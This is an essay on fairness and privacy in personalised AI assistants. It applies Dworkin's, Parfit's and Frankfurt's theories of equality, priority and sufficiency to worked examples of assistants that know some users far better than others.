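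*On-device processing* could let an assistant check the person's full medication list without sending it to a company. This restores the most knowledge with the least exposure to outsiders, although someone who can unlock the phone may still be able to read the list. The phone must be able to run a good enough model, and a small model might miss the interaction between the two medicines. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a workshop at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, notes that most memory systems still send personal data to outside models. It suggests letting a local model handle sensitive work and call on a larger one only with the user's explicit permission.

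With *disclosure for one task*, the person tells the assistant about the drug for this question only. The assistant can take the drug into account, and the company sees one fact instead of a whole medical history. But the person has to realize that the drug matters and mention it again next time. The exposure is brief only if the company doesn't keep the conversation.

*User-edited profiles* save people from repeating themselves and can let them leave out private details. Someone could write "don't suggest medicines that reduce stomach acid" without saying why. They could also correct a wrong guess, such as the one Gemini made from a parent's golf photos. But editing a profile doesn't delete the emails or photos behind it, and anyone who gets hold of the profile has a convenient list of personal facts.

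*Portable memory* lets people take what one assistant has learned about them to another. People who no longer trust a company can then leave it without starting over, though this doesn't help those who have no history to move.

The import tools now in use are fairly simple. Claude users, for example, can ask their old assistant to write out everything it remembers about them, then paste the result into Claude. This carries over a summary, including any mistakes in it. It also leaves personal data with two companies unless the user deletes the original data from the old assistant.

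The Stanford HAI report, published in March 2026, proposes a single memory that the user controls and many assistants can consult. Each assistant would get only what it needs for the current task. For example, a school could confirm a child's vaccinations without seeing the rest of the medical record. The system would log every access and let users withdraw permission. It would also separate what users have said about themselves from what a model has inferred, and record each entry's source and confidence, which the estimate of +1.8 lacked.

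This could restore more knowledge than the simple tools while exposing less information in each task. But it would put a lot of sensitive information in one place, and it is still a proposal. The report acknowledges that companies have no common format for these memories and no shared system of permissions.

### When worse service is a fair price

Some people knowingly accept worse service for privacy. The man in Chicago who leaves Personal Intelligence off may prefer a duller vacation plan to letting Gemini into his email. If he understands the trade and can change his mind later, Google hasn't wronged him by giving him a general plan. Google would treat him worse if it read his email anyway to improve the plan. Leaving the feature off can also make little difference to the service. According to Business Today, navigation, music, calls and ordinary questions still work in the car without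 it.

This argument doesn't apply to the woman in Madrid, who never had the choice. It is also weak when people don't know they are choosing. For example, most of the ChatGPT users in the study by Wang and colleagues were unaware of its list of memories.

A choice is less free when a company ties better service to something else. Google used to promise not to show personalized ads based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. According to *Googles Datenschutzerklärung und Werbung*, since October 16, 2026 its privacy policy has made an exception for people who share this content with other Google services that support such ads. Google says this depends on users' settings and that it won't base ads on sensitive categories such as religion, sexual orientation or health. The quoted policy doesn't make clear whether someone can turn off these ads and still get personalized answers. If they can't,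 people who want only better answers have to accept the ads too.

People are also less free to refuse when they need the service. Someone can withhold their data and accept a dull vacation plan, but refusing is much harder if a clinic only takes bookings through an assistant that requires access to their email. The risks of agreeing also differ between people, since the same privacy setting may expose one person to an unwanted ad and another to arrest.

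Even when people freely choose not to share data, their service should be no worse than the missing information makes unavoidable. In the assistant example, a user who shares nothing has an expected loss of 1. If a company deliberately gave such users a worse default that raised the loss to 1.5, the extra 0.5 would be pressure to share. The example of the two men in Chicago suggests a way to check for such pressure. Gemini has no personal data to use for people who refuse to connect their email or for people who have no email, so it should plan equally good vacations, on average, for both groups.

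## What equal treatment requires

Equal treatment is fairly easy to define when an assistant knows equally little about two people, but harder when it knows one of them much better. If the assistant has 36 signals from A and one from B, and chooses a setting for each separately, A's expected loss is 0.1 and B's is 0.8. The table shows what five standards would require.

| Standard | What it requires | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
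|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Use all the evidence about each person | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Equal loss, without new evidence | Discard 35 of A's signals | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Priority to the worse served | Keep the same settings, but try to learn about B first | 0.1 | 0.8, falling with each new signal |
| A minimum quality (here, a loss of at most 0.5) | Get three more signals from B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Equal opportunity to be known | Make the same effort equally informative for both, as it already is here | 0.1 | 0.8 now, 0.1 after 35 more signals |

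None of these standards requires giving both people the same answer. If an assistant gave everyone the average setting, everyone's expected loss would be 1. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem, in which three equally qualified students at a university career fair each want to interview with a different employer. A rule that equally qualified people must get similar outcomes forbids giving each student their favorite, but allows giving all three whatever most students prefer.

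### Equal consideration of interests

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that everyone's interests should be "given the same weight as the like interests of any other being". TheCollector's *What is Peter Singer’s Principle of Equal Consideration?* explains that equal consideration can lead to different treatment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related distinction in "The DeFunis Case", an essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books. *Equal treatment* means getting the same share of something, such as one vote each. *Treatment as an equal* means getting the same concern and respect as anyone else. Dworkin imagines having one dose of medicine and two children with the same disease, which is killing one and only making the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would not show them equal concern, even though it would give them equal chances.

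Dworkin considers treatment as an equal the more fundamental right, and an assistant that weights people equally seems to respect it, because it does the best it can for each person with the evidence it has. A benefits more, but B has no reason to want A's setting. If A's signals average +2 and B's one signal is −2, the assistant gives A a setting of 1.8 and B a setting of −0.4. A's setting would raise B's expected loss from 0.8 to 5.64. Kim and colleagues discuss a fairness test called *envy-freeness*, which is met when nobody would prefer what somebody else received. A and B pass because neither would prefer the other's setting. B envies how well the assistant knows A, but the test doesn't measure that.

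Equal weights also prevents the assistant from favoring A just because A's needs are easier to see. People have long debated a similar bias in rescue and health policy, where far more is often spent to save one trapped miner than on precautions that would save more miners on average. Some philosophers defend this because the trapped miner faces almost certain death, while the precautions would spare each of the others only a small risk. Critics reply that those small risks will kill people who are just as real, although nobody can name them yet. A resembles the trapped miner. B's possible losses are harder to picture, but of every 100 people who send the same first message as B, about four have an ideal setting of −2 or below, and they will lose a lot from a bad guess. Under equal weights, the assistant counts those losses in full, even though nobody knows which four people will bear them.

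B can still object that equal concern is worth little if it always comes with worse service. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) helps explain the disagreement. He imagines people who try to distribute something equally but fail through no fault of their own. They have something to correct if the result itself matters, but not if they wanted equal shares only to avoid favoritism. The defender of equal weights can reply that no other setting is better for B on the evidence. That is a good defense of the setting, but it doesn't explain why the company has so little evidence about B. B also has an interest in being understood, and equal consideration should include it.

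### Equal loss and leveling down

A standard of equal loss would be attractive if the assistant could reduce B's loss to 0.1, but that takes 35 more signals. Until they arrive, the assistant can equalize the losses only by serving A worse. If it discards all but one of A's signals, A's loss rises to 0.8, the same as B's, and B is no better off.

Philosophers call this *leveling down*. Parfit objects that if inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that reduced the rich to the level of the poor would be good in one way, even if it helped no one. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this kind of conclusion. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is blind, though he wouldn't blind anybody, because other things matter more than equality. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory should be plausible about which facts make an outcome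 better, as well as reach acceptable overall verdicts.

The objection is convincing in this case. Discarding A's signals wouldn't improve the answers B gets, and B might never learn that the assistant had done it. A supporter of equality can avoid the objection by claiming only that B should be brought up to A's level. Parfit describes a view like this, in which people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. But the assistant can't act on this view until it has more evidence about B.

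Formal fairness rules can also allow leveling down. Kim and colleagues point out that canceling every interview at the career fair would satisfy the rule about similar outcomes. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure based only on equality ranks the first model higher, although the second gives one person 0.02 less and the other four more.

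Discarding A's signals has a different effect when A and B share a briefing. Averaged across all the pairs the assistant might meet, discarding them lowers B's expected loss from 1.075 to 0.9, because the briefing no longer follows A so closely, and raises A's from 0.375 to 0.9. Because B gains, this isn't leveling down, but A loses three units for each unit B gains.

To equalize loss, a company would also have to spend the most on whoever is hardest to please. Dworkin raised this problem for the idea of making everyone equally satisfied. As course notes from Pomona College explain, people with expensive tastes would then get more than people with modest ones. Someone whose preferred style changes from day to day might send signals with a noise variance of 40. The assistant would need 360 signals to serve them as well as A, ten times as many as it has from A. But a dialect that the assistant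 reads badly can produce the same noise, and speaking a dialect is not an expensive taste.

### Priority to people who are badly served

Parfit's alternative is the *priority view*, which says that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares being worse off to being high on a mountain, where people would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. Similarly, B's loss of 0.8 would matter just as much if A didn't exist. On this view, therefore, making A's service worse achieves nothing.

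Heidari and colleagues use a similar measure, but justify it by what a cautious person would choose without knowing whose place they would take. They raise each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and average the results, much as Park and colleagues did to express aversion to inequality. With a power of one half, five benefits of 0.8 score 0.894 and the unequal set above scores 0.996. Benefits of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 have the same total as five of 0.8, but score only 0.884. An equal distribution therefore scores higher than an unequal one with the same total, but an unequal distribution can still score higher if four people gain a lot and one loses very little.

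Like maximin, priority has no effect on separate settings. It can affect shared choices and who gets the next question or the developer's next improvement. In the briefing, giving B's loss about 1.34 times the weight of A's equalizes their expected losses, which is the maximin result. A steeper rule could count the square of each person's actual loss, so that a loss of 4 counts 16 times as much as a loss of 1. This moves the briefing to 0.47, slightly past the maximin choice of 0.54, because it gives extra weight to the chance that B's needs are very unusual.

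The main difficulty is that someone who is badly served may not be badly off. B could be a wealthy executive and A a disabled person living on benefits. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people whose lives are worse as a whole, people who are worse off at the moment, or people with more urgent needs, and shows that these criteria can favor different people. None of them is the same as having a high expected loss from an assistant.

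A company could reply that it can't compare people's whole lives, and that trying to would mean prying into them. But it usually has better evidence about what is at stake in a request. If B asks about chest pain while A is polishing a newsletter, B's need is more urgent, however rich B is. When the stakes are similar, it is reasonable to give priority to the person with the higher expected loss, though this is only a rough guide to who most needs help.

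### An equal say in the shared briefing

B might want equal influence on the briefing rather than equal loss. With equal weights, A's average moves the briefing 4.5 times as far as B's does, which is the ratio of their reliabilities. If the assistant gives B's loss 4.5 times the weight of A's, the two averages have equal influence, and the briefing moves from 0.7 to 0.

| | Equal weights | 4.5 times the weight for B |
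|---|---|---|
| Effect of a one-unit change in A's average | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Effect of a one-unit change in B's average | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Expected loss with signals of +2 and −2: A | 1.31 | 3.34 |
| Expected loss with signals of +2 and −2: B | 2.01 | 0.96 |
| Total | 3.32 | 4.30 |
| Expected loss across all such pairs: A | 0.375 | 0.836 |
| Expected loss across all such pairs: B | 1.075 | 0.836 |
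| Total | 1.450 | 1.673 |

This rule has advantages that its higher total does not reflect. It gives people in B's position a lower loss on average, and it has the lowest total of any rule in which both averages have the same effect, including splitting the difference. An equal say can also have value of its own. Dworkin notes that everyone has a right to an equal vote even if some other arrangement would better serve the collective welfare. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* discusses the philosopher John Taurek's claim about a drug that can save either one person or five. Taurek would toss a coin, so that each of the six has the same chance of survival. The paper accepts that this has some moral value.

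But the rule achieves equality mostly by reducing A's influence, which falls by nearly two thirds, while B's rises only from 0.10 to 0.16. B's signal is still mostly noise, and moving the briefing to 0 has about a one in five chance of leaving B worse off.

The reweighted rule can also make little sense when A and B agree. If both ask for +2, equal weights put the briefing at 1.1, but the reweighted rule puts it at 0.65. If both really want +2, reweighting raises each person's loss from 0.81 to 1.81.

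Concern for the worse served person also doesn't easily justify a weight of 4.5, because A has by far the higher expected loss when the briefing is at 0. A rule that counted only extreme losses could justify going that far, but the justification would be based on unlikely disasters, not on B's say.

Whether B should have an equal say depends on what the briefing is for. If A and B have a right to decide together how their office works, equal influence is reasonable, though someone could also ask them to discuss it. If the briefing is a service to them, the assistant should aim at what they are likely to need, and hearing more from B is a better remedy than giving B's signals extra weight. Three more signals from B averaging −2 would move the briefing to 0.4 if all signals were weighted equally.

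A developer who wants people to have an equal say should state that openly as a rule. Dworkin discusses a law school that might give less weight to some minority applicants' test scores on the ground that the tests measure their ability poorly. He would call this devious if the school did it deliberately to admit the people it had already decided to favor. Giving less weight to a poor measurement, as shrinkage does, is good practice, but a developer should not change the weights to get a particular result and then claim the change was made for accuracy.

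### A minimum quality for everyone

Another answer is that B needs good enough service, whatever A gets. This follows Harry Frankfurt's *doctrine of sufficiency*. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?*, Frankfurt thinks that what matters morally is whether people have enough to be reasonably content, and that how much is enough can differ with a person's aims and circumstances. B's expected loss of 0.8 may be low enough for a dinner recipe, while even A's 0.1 may be too high for advice on combining medicines.

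If the limit is 0.5, the assistant needs three more signals from B, far fewer than the 35 needed for equality, and A loses nothing unless asking for them uses time or money that would have helped A. But the limit here is an average over people in B's position. Someone whose ideal setting is 2 needs 11 signals, not four, to get below 0.5. Heidari and colleagues set an even looser limit, on average welfare across everyone, so very good results for some people can make up for poor results for others.

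A company could also meet the minimum by refusing to serve people it knows little about. No user would then fall below the minimum, but B would have no assistant at all. To prevent this, the company would have to count the people it turns away as well as the people it serves.

Frankfurt claims that inequality doesn't matter once everyone has enough. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* argues that this claim holds the sufficiency view back. Suppose A and B apply for the same job and the assistant writes both their cover letters. B's letter is good, but A's includes a well-chosen story from an old conversation, and A gets the job. B's letter was less likely to succeed because A's was better. Supporters of a minimum can reply that in a competition, what counts as enough depends on what rivals have. That seems right, but the minimum then starts to look like equality. A fixed minimum makes more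 sense for recipes and travel plans, where a good answer for A doesn't make B's answer less useful.

### The same understanding for the same effort

Parfit notes that most egalitarians don't object to inequalities that result from people's own choices, and some therefore argue for equal *opportunity* for well-being. A similar standard for AI would require that the same effort by two people give the AI the same understanding of their interests. A sent 36 signals and B sent one, and each signal is equally informative. If B sends 35 more, B's expected loss will fall to 0.1, the same as A's, so the current gap is fair by this standard.

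It isn't fair to someone whose language the system reads poorly, because the assistant learns less from 36 of their messages than from 36 of A's. It also isn't fair to someone who types slowly because of a disability. If each message takes this person three times as much effort, they send only 12 in the time A takes to send 36, and their expected loss is 0.25. A developer could help the first person by improving how the system reads their language, and the second by offering questions they can answer with one tap. Making A's messages less informative would also equalize the opportunity, so this standard needs the same protection against leveling down as equal loss does.

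An assistant can know some people's interests well even though they made no effort to inform it. The woman in Madrid wrote 15 years of email to her friends and family without intending to help Gemini plan her vacations. Parfit would call such an advantage a windfall. The standard allows an assistant to use the email if she agrees, but it also gives developers a reason to find quick ways for people without such records to say what they want.

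A standard based on effort has to account for the fact that effort isn't entirely a choice. Parfit suggests that the ability to try hard may be another talent people are born with, and someone with two jobs and three children may have no time to teach an assistant their preferences. This is a good reason to measure effort by how much it demands of a person instead of counting messages. The standard is still worth keeping, because a developer can at least test for the worst failures. The developer could give people who write in English and people who write in Tamil ten minutes each to explain what they want, then see how well the assistant predicts their choices. A persistent gap would show that one group got less from the same effort, whatever the reason.

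### Whether the reason for being little known matters

Suppose four people each have an expected loss of 0.8. The first has turned off the assistant's memory. The second can't afford the plan with better memory. The third writes in a language with so little text that nobody has yet built a good model for it. The fourth writes in a dialect that the developer could support fairly easily but has never tested.

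These differences affect what the company should do next, but not which setting is best for any of them today. The company has no duty to learn more about the first person if that person made an informed choice.

A company that charges for its assistant to remember users turns differences in income into differences in how well the assistant understands people, even though the company didn't make its poorer users poor and they didn't choose to be. Charging for extra features is not necessarily unjust, but the case for including basic memory in the free plan grows stronger as people come to depend on the assistant for things they can't easily do without.

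For the third person, it matters whether inequality is bad in itself or only when someone has done wrong. Parfit imagines someone about to share out goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. A person who objects only to unfair actions may see no need to redistribute anything. A developer could say the same about the shortage of text in the third person's language, which it didn't cause. This is a reasonable answer as long as the problem can't be solved. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Parfit quotes, held that questions of justice don't arise about what nobody can change.

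The fourth person's case shows the limits of that excuse. The developer didn't create the dialect or decide how much people wrote in it, but it chose the training data, decided what to test and sold the result. That makes it much more like someone distributing goods than like a natural cause. Its responsibility also grows with time, because a gap that was unavoidable at launch becomes neglect if the developer ignores a cheap remedy for years.

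Parfit warns that showing that an advantage is undeserved doesn't show that anyone has to remove it. English speakers did nothing to earn an assistant that understands them well, so they can't complain of injustice if a developer spends its next year improving the assistant's Tamil. But showing that the developer should do this requires a further argument, either from priority for the worse off or from equal opportunity.

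A company also shouldn't investigate why its AI knows little about a person before helping them. It would have to ask about their income, education or reasons for secrecy, which would demand the most personal information from the people who have shared the least. The company can address the causes without investigating individuals, by improving its AI's performance in a language for everyone who uses it and letting anyone turn memory off.

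### A duty to learn about people fairly

A hospital doctor who shares no language with a patient can still use the available knowledge fairly, by examining the patient carefully and choosing the best treatment on the evidence. But if the hospital has many such patients and never hires an interpreter, it has failed in a different duty to acquire knowledge fairly.

The same distinction applies to A and B. An assistant uses its knowledge fairly if it weights their interests equally, shrinks its estimates by the right amount and ignores facts irrelevant to the request. Even if it does all this perfectly for a year, B's expected loss can stay at 0.8. The duty to learn falls mainly on the developer, which decides which languages to improve, whom to ask for feedback and how much the assistant may remember.

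Equal weighting works much less well as a guide to learning about people's interests. Suppose a service has 100 users who have each sent four signals. The noise variance is 4 for 90 of them and 40 for the other 10, who write in a dialect. The developer can make only one of two upgrades. The first would cut the variance from 4 to 2 for the 90, and the second would cut it from 40 to 4 for the 10.

| | Expected loss, each of the 90 | Expected loss, each of the 10 | Total |
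|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 0.50 | 0.91 | 54.1 |
| First upgrade | 0.33 | 0.91 | 39.1 |
| Second upgrade | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50.0 |

The first upgrade is better under equal weights because it lowers the total loss by 15, compared with about 4 for the second. The second makes everyone's loss equal, brings all 100 people within a limit of 0.5 and lets the same effort produce the same understanding. It is also better under priority if a unit of loss to the group of 10 counts at least 3.7 times as much as a unit to the group of 90.

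These standards conflict. The philosopher Carl Knight similarly argues, against Dworkin, that equality and the total amount of advantage both matter, and that part of Dworkin's principle of equal concern seems to support the total. The 90 could fairly say that equal concern for 100 people should include concern for the larger overall gain.

The second upgrade is still a reasonable choice here. Each of the 10 gains 0.41, while each of the 90 forgoes a gain of only 0.17 and already gets acceptable service. If the second upgrade reduced the loss of the 10 only from 0.91 to 0.90, the first would be the better choice. A duty to learn about people doesn't require unlimited spending on tiny improvements.

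Upgrades like the second can also help more than asking extra questions. If a dialect speaker has already sent 36 messages with a noise variance of 40, their expected loss is 0.53. If the assistant kept those messages and can reread them with a noise variance of 4, the loss falls to 0.1 without further effort from the user. Anyone who later writes in the dialect also benefits.

A developer could choose the first kind of upgrade every year, and each choice could produce the greatest total benefit. But if the dialect speakers complained that the assistant still misunderstood them, saying that it had always given their interests equal weight would not answer them, because their complaint would be about what the developer had chosen to learn.
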